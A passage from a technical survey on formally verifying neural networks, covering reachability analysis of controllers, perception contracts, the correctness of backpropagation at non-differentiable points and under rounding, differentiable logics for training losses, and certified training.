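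| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | undecided | 95 s |

The big advantage is that the verification is automatic, so nobody had to find an invariant or write a proof by hand. When CORA found a violation, it could produce a run that led to it. Most of these systems also have more complicated physics than the car.

The main weakness shows in the docking benchmark, where simulated spacecraft behaved stably but CORA's computed set of states grew so large that the tool could prove nothing. For the pole on a cart, CORA reduced the starting range of each of four quantities to 40% of its original width, leaving only 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, of the original starting set.

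The tools also simplify some problems. In an aircraft benchmark derived from a relative of ACAS Xu, the pilot can respond to each advisory with several accelerations. CORA tested only two strategies, always choosing the middle acceleration and always choosing the one that brought the aircraft closer together. The second may not be the worst case, because each choice also affects which advisories the networks give later. Another tool, immrax, assumes that the controller reacts continuously, although most of the benchmarks update it only at intervals.

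Daggitt and colleagues object mainly to the limited period, which they say is rarely more than a few hundred time steps. A reachability tool can sometimes remove the limit by showing that every state at some later step lies inside the starting set, since the same argument can then repeat forever. This would not work directly in the car example, because the wind can shift by 1 in the same direction at every step. Its speed therefore has no upper limit, and neither does the sideways velocity the car needs to counter it. The states never return to a fixed set, even though the position stays within 3 metres. A person can see that the growing quantities cancel, and can leave them out of the invariant.

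Reachability analysis suits a manoeuvre with a definite end, such as a landing, if the tool can keep the sets of reachable states small. Composing proofs suits a system that has to run indefinitely, if someone can find an invariant that the system will maintain as long as the network has a particular property.

### When the input is a camera image

In all these examples, the network receives a few measured quantities. If the car found its position with a camera instead, the proof would need a function from the car's position to the image, covering every road surface, shadow and dirty lens, and nobody can write such a function. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that Vehicle's method does not easily extend to computer vision, because it lacks clear criteria for a correct answer there.

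Angello Astorga and colleagues proposed a partial solution in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (2023). A perception contract specifies which errors in the network's estimate leave the system safe. The proof about the car can then assume the contract and leave out images. The cross-wind proof is already similar, since it assumes only that each reading is within 0.25 of the true position. It would hold unchanged for a camera and network that met this condition.

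A contract does not have to require accuracy everywhere. Imagine a simpler car that must stay within 3 metres of the centre. At each step it moves towards the centre by half its estimated distance, and the wind pushes it by up to 0.5. If it is really 2.8 metres to the right, it stays on the road as long as

−3 ≤ 2.8 − estimate/2 − 0.5 and 2.8 − estimate/2 + 0.5 ≤ 3.

Any estimate between 0.6 and 10.6 satisfies both conditions. The network could be wrong by more than 2 metres in one direction and more than 7 in the other without causing an accident. An engineer who demanded an error below 0.25 might reject a safe network.

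Engineers still have to show that the network meets the contract, and without a definition of the possible images, the evidence has to come from samples. If they test 10,000 independent images and find no violation, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of violations is below about 0.03%. At ten images a second, that bound allows about eleven violations an hour. The calculation also assumes that the test images resemble the ones the car will encounter. Violations are likely to come in runs, because a network that misjudges one foggy frame will probably misjudge the next.

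## Whether training can be given a meaning that proofs can use

The proofs described so far start from a trained network. If the network lacks the required property, the usual remedy is to retrain it with the property built into the loss function. Training adjusts the weights by following the gradient of the loss, so a proof about training needs an account of both what the computed gradient is and what a low loss implies about the property.

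### What backpropagation computes

A gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. Backpropagation, the reverse-mode differentiation described earlier, saves the values from a forward run and multiplies by the derivative of each step on the way back. Take a single neuron with no activation function and the loss (wx + b − t)², where t is the target. With w = 2, x = 3, b = 1 and t = 5, the calculation is

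| Step | Value | Derivative of the loss with respect to this value |
|---|---|---|
| p = wx | 6 | 4 |
| q = p + b | 7 | 4 |
| r = q − t | 2 | 2r = 4 |
| loss = r² | 4 | 1 |

The computer fills in the values from top to bottom and the derivatives from bottom to top. Since p changes by x = 3 for each unit of w, the derivative for w is 4 × 3 = 12. Raising w by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.12.

Forward mode carries a derivative along with each value as the program runs. It is simpler than reverse mode, but each run computes the derivative for only one weight, so a network with a million weights would need a million runs. Reverse mode computes the derivatives of a single loss with respect to all the weights in one backward pass.

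Both modes use the chain rule, which assumes that every step has a derivative. ReLU has none at 0, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1, and TensorFlow and PyTorch use 0 there. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, repeat a known example of what can go wrong. It is the two-neuron network from earlier with a minus sign in place of the plus:

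ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

This function equals x for every x, so its derivative is 1 everywhere. But at x = 0 both neurons receive 0, and backpropagation uses a slope of 0 for each, so it computes a derivative of 0.

Choosing another slope does not solve the problem. If the slope at 0 is c, backpropagation returns c + c for this program, which is correct only when c = ½. But ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(−x) also equals x, and for that program backpropagation returns c² + c, which is ¾ instead of 1 when c = ½.

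The same error occurs without ReLU. *A Simple Differentiable Programming Language* (Abadi and Plotkin, 2019) gives the program "if x = 0 then 0 else x". Its output is always x, so its derivative should be 1 everywhere, but at 0 the program takes the first branch, a constant whose derivative is 0. Some systems differentiate both branches in the source code, while PyTorch and JAX record the operations that ran and differentiate the recording. Both methods wrongly return 0 as the derivative at 0. The computed gradient therefore depends on how the program is written as well as on the function it computes.

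### Proofs that exclude the kinks

*Correctness of Automatic Differentiation via Diffeologies and Categorical Gluing* (Huot, Staton and Vákár, 2020) covers only programs built from smooth operations, such as addition, multiplication and the sigmoid function. Differentiation is then correct everywhere, and the difficulty comes from the programming language, which lets a programmer write a function `layer` that takes a neuron as its argument and returns a whole layer. Calculus defines the derivative of the neuron but has no standard derivative for `layer`.

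Their method, mainly in forward mode, replaces every number with a pair holding its value and its derivative. Multiplication, for instance, becomes

(x, x′) × (y, y′) = (xy, xy′ + x′y).

The proof relates each smooth curve to the curve of its derivatives and shows that every construct in the language, including functions that take other functions as arguments, preserves this relation. The theorem covers a sigmoid network assembled from reusable parts but not a ReLU network.

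Abadi and Plotkin do allow conditionals and recursion. They define their language both by how a computer runs and differentiates a program and by the mathematical function and derivative that the program stands for, then prove that the two definitions agree. To make this possible, they replace the test x < 0 with a version that is undefined when x is 0, so ReLU is undefined there too. Every derivative the language produces is correct, but a network with zero biases would return nothing for an all-black image. Mazza and Pagani (2020), in *Automatic Differentiation in PCF*, call this behaviour "somewhat unexpected".

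### Proofs that the errors are rare

Mazza and Pagani keep the ordinary meaning of ReLU and ask how often differentiation fails. They call an input *stable* if all sufficiently close inputs take the same branches through the program. For ReLU, 0.3 is stable but 0 is not. At a stable input the program behaves like one with no branches, so differentiation gives the right answer whenever a derivative exists.

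The unstable inputs provably have measure zero, so an input drawn from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being one of them. There can still be infinitely many. For example, the program "if xy = 0 then 0 else xy" always returns xy, but at the point (2, 0) backpropagation gives the gradient (0, 0) instead of (0, 2). It fails this way at every point on the two axes except the origin, which is an infinite set of points with no area. The theorem holds for both forward and reverse mode, in a language that can express any computation.

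*On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2020) shows that it is faulty to skip such a proof on the grounds that kinks are rare, as people often do. Let f(x) = ½ for every x, and let g(y) = ReLU(y − ½) + ½. Each function has a derivative almost everywhere, and so does their composition, which is constant. But f sends every input to ½, the one point where g has a kink, so the chain rule always requires a derivative of g that does not exist. The paper also gives two continuous functions, each differentiable almost everywhere, whose composition has no derivative on half of the interval from 0 to 1.

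Functions like the second pair don't arise in practice, and the paper defines a class that excludes them. A function belongs to the class if analytic functions (those that equal their own Taylor series) describe its pieces and the boundaries between them. Nearly every function used in deep learning qualifies. Differentiating the formula on each piece gives an *intensional derivative*, which exists everywhere, obeys the chain rule and equals the ordinary derivative almost everywhere.

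An intensional derivative need not be unique. For example, ReLU can be written in three pieces: 0 for negative numbers, 2x at the single point 0, and x for positive numbers. The formula 2x gives the right value at 0, but its derivative is 2. So the theorem establishes that backpropagation computes a derivative of *some* description of the function, and at a kink that derivative may poorly reflect how the function itself behaves.

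*Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects* (2025) favours another definition, *conservative fields*, which allow a set of possible gradients at each point and give a basis for proving that training methods converge. *Distribution Theoretic Semantics for Non-Smooth Differentiable Programming* (2022) uses distributions to handle repeated differentiation. Backpropagation gives ReLU a second derivative of 0 everywhere, although ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at 0. A distribution can represent the second derivative as a spike at that point.

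### What changes on a real computer

A computer stores finitely many numbers, and any finite set has measure zero. A theorem that differentiation is correct *almost everywhere* therefore allows it to be wrong at every number the computer can store.

The 2023 paper by Lee and colleagues shows how to build such a program. Imagine a computer whose only numbers are 0 and 1. The program

−x + [ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)] + [ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x)]

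equals x − 1, so its derivative is 1. At x = 0 the first bracket contributes 0 instead of 1, and at x = 1 the second one does. Backpropagation returns −1 + 0 + 1 = 0 in one case and −1 + 1 + 0 = 0 in the other. The same construction works for any finite set of numbers. (The paper's general formula for the wrong answer is itself slightly off, since it would give −½ here, but the argument survives.)

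Lee and colleagues prove that if every neuron has its own adjustable bias, backpropagation gives the true derivative with respect to the weights and biases wherever one exists. Adding biases to the earlier example gives ReLU(w + b₁) − ReLU(−w + b₂). When all three parameters are 0, changing b₁ alone reaches a kink, so the network has no derivative there, and the 0 that backpropagation returns does not contradict the theorem. That 0 is also a reasonable substitute, because it is the derivative at nearby settings where both neurons are inactive. Lee and colleagues also prove that, with these biases, backpropagation always returns a limit of nearby derivatives, provided the slope it uses at each kink is itself a limit of nearby slopes.

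They also prove that the share of parameter settings at which the network has no derivative is at most n/M, where n is the number of kinks in all the activation functions and M is the number of values each parameter can take. For a network with a million ReLUs and 32-bit parameters, this bound is about 0.02%. It grows with the number of training examples in the loss, reaching about 23% for a batch of 1,000. If the same network has 16-bit parameters, the bound exceeds 100% even for one example and is useless. Some networks reach at least half the bound, so a better proof could not lower it by more than half in general.

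The bias condition excludes many popular designs. A convolutional layer uses one bias for many outputs, so backpropagation can be wrong there even where a derivative exists. A similar bound limits how often this happens. The results may not apply to networks with max pooling or connections that skip over a ReLU.

They also assume that backpropagation does no rounding. Lee and colleagues cite experiments by Bertoin and colleagues, who sampled 32-bit weights and checked whether changing ReLU's slope at 0 from 0 to 1 changed the gradient for any input in a dataset. It never did in 64-bit calculations, but it often did in 32-bit or 16-bit calculations, in some cases for every setting of the weights sampled. Rounding evidently makes exact zeros much more common than expected from the theory of continuous distributions.

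Park, Park and Hwang (2026), in *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions*, include rounding in both the forward and backward passes. They show that for almost any function and almost any choice of gradients, some floating-point network computes the function while backpropagation returns the chosen gradients, which could all be zero.

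Rounding can make a gradient disappear in a network of only four multiplications. Suppose the network multiplies its input by 2⁸⁰ twice and then by 2⁻⁸⁰ twice. In single precision, if the input is below about 10⁻¹², no step overflows and the output equals the input. The backward pass multiplies the same factors in reverse order, so it first computes 2⁻⁸⁰ × 2⁻⁸⁰ = 2⁻¹⁶⁰, which is too small to store and rounds to 0. The computed gradient is therefore 0 instead of 1.

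Park and colleagues suggest that manipulated gradients could protect a network against gradient-based attacks. But the network may still have counterexamples that are just harder to find, and the same problem made SoundnessBench difficult. The theorem shows that networks with such gradients exist, but not that ordinary training produces them.

A proof about a finished network still holds if training used wrong gradients, because the verifier checks the final weights, however training produced them. The meaning of the gradient does matter for theorems about training, such as TorchLean's theorem about backpropagation, and for properties that involve a derivative.

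### Categories of learners

Some researchers describe the whole training step, including the update to the weights, using category theory, the mathematics of how things compose. In *Backprop as Functor*, Brendan Fong, David Spivak and Rémy Tuyéras define a *learner* as a set of parameters with three functions: one computes an output, one updates the parameters after an example, and one computes a corrected input to pass back to the previous layer. They prove that, for a fixed step size and a suitable measure of error, joining two networks and turning the result into a learner gives the same learner as turning each network into a learner and then joining them. Bruno Gavranović and colleagues argued in 2024 that category theory could also describe network architectures, covering recurrent networks and networks that respect symmetries in one framework. *Categorical semantics of a simple differential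 programming language* (2021), which is closer to practice, models Abadi and Plotkin's language and uses axioms about repeated derivatives to suggest a more efficient way of running it. This work explains why backpropagation can proceed one layer at a time, but it does not establish that training will converge or that a trained network has any particular property.

### Turning a formula into a loss

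To train for a property, an engineer needs a number that falls as the network gets closer to satisfying it. A *differentiable logic* produces that number from a formula, and Vehicle's compiler uses such a logic to generate loss functions. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, compare seven of these logics.

DL2, which came out of machine learning, gives a true statement the value 0 and a false one a positive penalty:

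- a ≤ b becomes max(a − b, 0)
- "and" becomes addition
- "or" becomes multiplication

Product logic is a fuzzy logic, so its truth values run from 0 (false) to 1 (true). For truth values a and b, "and" is ab and "or" is a + b − ab. Affeldt and colleagues add a comparison scaled to the same range. For positive numbers x and y, the value of x ≤ y is 1 if the comparison is true and 1 − (x − y)/(x + y) otherwise. The loss is 1 minus the value of the formula.

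Suppose the requirement is "y₁ ≤ 1 and y₂ ≤ 3", and the network currently returns y₁ = 3 and y₂ = 5.

| | y₁ ≤ 1 | y₂ ≤ 3 | Both | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 2 | 2 | 2 + 2 | 4 |
| Product logic | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 | 0.625 |

Both outputs are too high by 2, and DL2 penalises them equally. Product logic penalises y₁ more because its error is proportionally larger. Neither choice is obviously right, but the two losses will move the weights in different directions.

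For this formula both translations are *sound*, since the loss is 0 only when both conditions are true. Soundness can fail for other formulas. Łukasiewicz logic, another fuzzy logic, has a form of "or" that adds the two values and caps the sum at 1. For "y₁ ≤ 1 or y₂ ≤ 3" it adds 0.5 and 0.75 and gives 1. The loss is then 0 although both conditions are false, so training would not correct them. In product logic, "not" turns 0 into 1 and every other value into 0. Applying it twice to the false statement y₁ ≤ 1 gives first 0 and then 1, which counts as completely true. DL2 avoids this by allowing "not" only on comparisons and replacing "not (a ≤ b)" with "a > b".

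Logicians also expect "A and A" to mean the same as A, a law called *idempotence*. This law fails in DL2. If two engineers each add y₁ ≤ 1 to the specification, the penalty rises from 2 to 4, and training gives that condition twice the weight. The law also fails in product logic, where "A and A" has the value 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 when A has the value 0.5.

Taking the smaller of the two values, as Gödel logic does, restores idempotence but loses useful gradients. In the example the smaller value is 0.5, from y₁. If y₂ improves from 5 to 3, the result is still 0.5, so training does not reward the improvement. Gödel logic therefore lacks *shadow-lifting*, which requires roughly that making any one condition truer makes the whole conjunction truer.

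| Logic | "And" | "A and A" equals A | Grouping makes no difference | Shadow-lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | smaller value | yes | yes | no |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | no | yes | no |
| Product | ab | no | yes | yes |
| DL2 | sum of penalties | no | yes | yes |
| STL, with a finite parameter ν | weighted average that leans towards the worst condition | yes | no | yes |

No row has three ticks, and none could. Varnai and Dimarogonas, who designed the STL translation, proved that the three properties are incompatible. A short calculation shows why, for an "and" with ordinary derivatives. Fix a value p, and let d be the rate at which "p and q" rises with q when q = p. Shadow-lifting makes d positive. By the other two laws,

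p and (p and q) = (p and p) and q = p and q.

The left side rises at the rate d² and the right side at the rate d, so d must be 1. The same argument gives a rate of 1 for the first position. If both values rise together, then "p and p" rises at the rate 1 + 1 = 2, but it equals p, which rises at the rate 1.

### What the formal proofs found

Affeldt and colleagues first formalised these logics in the proof assistant Rocq, then called Coq, for a 2024 conference paper, and the 2026 version extends that work. They give all the logics a common syntax. Each formula's type records which connectives it may use, so Rocq rejects a DL2 formula with "not" in front of a compound statement.

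The team found mistakes in earlier papers. Some of its members had extended the fuzzy logics with comparisons and wrongly assumed that the scaled values stayed between 0 and 1, which they had thought too obvious to prove. The original argument that STL has shadow-lifting also omitted some cases and did not mention that it needed L'Hôpital's rule, a theorem about limits of fractions, which the team had to add to Rocq's mathematical library.

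The 2026 paper adds an algebraic comparison and rules of deduction. It gives DL2 its first proof rules and proves them sound. It also proves that STL's "and" approaches the minimum of its inputs as ν grows. In the limit, the way inputs are grouped no longer matters, but shadow-lifting fails, so an engineer choosing ν must balance logical laws against useful gradients. Affeldt and colleagues think product logic and DL2 are the most promising options for combining good algebra, shadow-lifting and proof rules.

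Thomas Flinkow and colleagues have instead compared differentiable logics by experiment, training networks with them and checking the results with a verifier. Affeldt and colleagues object that such experiments cannot give a principled answer about which logic to use. The objection seems fair, because whoever runs the experiment has to weight the loss from the formula against the ordinary loss from the data, and a poor result may come from the weights instead of the logic. But the formal work doesn't settle the choice either, since none of its theorems predicts which loss will train a better network.

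The formalisation also leaves out the quantifier "for every", which is needed to state robustness. No program can evaluate a penalty at infinitely many inputs, so adversarial training reduces it only at the bad inputs that an attack finds. A sound translation guarantees that the property holds at each point where the penalty is 0, but not at points the attack did not find.

### Training on proved bounds

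*Certified training* closes that gap by putting the verifier's bounds into the loss. Each training step computes bounds on the outputs for a whole region of inputs, then reduces the highest loss those bounds allow.

The two-neuron network shows how certified training differs from training on points. Give its neurons adjustable output weights, so that y = a ReLU(x) + b ReLU(−x), and start with a = b = 1. The property is y ≤ 1.5 for x between −1 and 1. The largest output is 1, so an attack finds no violation and a DL2 loss is 0. But the interval bound is a + b = 2, so certified training adds a penalty of 0.5. Reducing both weights to 0.75 lowers the bound to 1.5, which removes the penalty and allows interval bounds to prove the property without splitting into cases.

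After training, the network returns 0.75 at x = 1, where it used to return 1. The original network already had the property, and training made it less accurate only because the bounds were loose. Linear relaxation would have given the exact maximum, so training would not have changed the weights. In larger networks every practical bound is loose to some degree, and this looseness causes part of the lost accuracy.

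If a sound bound computed during training satisfies the property over a region, the calculation has proved the property there, apart from rounding error. The proof covers only regions around training examples, so new images need their own proofs. Several training methods also deliberately use bounds tighter than a proof would allow. For both reasons, a separate verifier still has to check the result.

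Training with bounds greatly reduces accuracy. The two photograph classifiers that Kaulen trained for VNN-COMP 2026 classified about 85% of test images correctly, well below the figure for ordinary networks on the similar CIFAR-10 task. Part of that difference is due to size, since the ordinary networks are usually much larger.

Most certified training aims at local robustness, where the region is a small box around a known example and the condition on the output is simple. The method can also handle other properties if bounding them over a region takes little computation, as with controllers trained on sets of states. It has no obvious way to handle a formula with many alternatives or a property of the system over a long period.

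### Whether verification becomes easier

The clearest evidence comes from the robot benchmark in the ARCH-COMP report, where CORA took about 200 times as long to verify the controller with ordinary training as the one trained on sets of states. Both controllers were safe, so the difference was in how easy it was to find the proof. This is only one benchmark, but a plausible explanation is that training on bounds favours weights for which the bounds are tight, as in the two-neuron example.

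Lipschitz training greatly increased the share of images on which Casadio and colleagues could verify standard robustness. But the network was probably not robust on some of those images before training, so the figures do not show how much of the increase came from the network becoming more robust and how much from it becoming easier to verify.

There is less reason to expect training with differentiable logics to make proofs easier. Their losses depend on the network's outputs at individual points, and two networks with the same outputs at those points can have very different bounds. Such training can remove counterexamples that a verifier would otherwise find, but it does not directly favor networks with short proofs.

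Certified training does not remove the need for powerful solvers either. Kaulen trained classifiers for provable robustness, yet α,β-CROWN still timed out on some queries about them.
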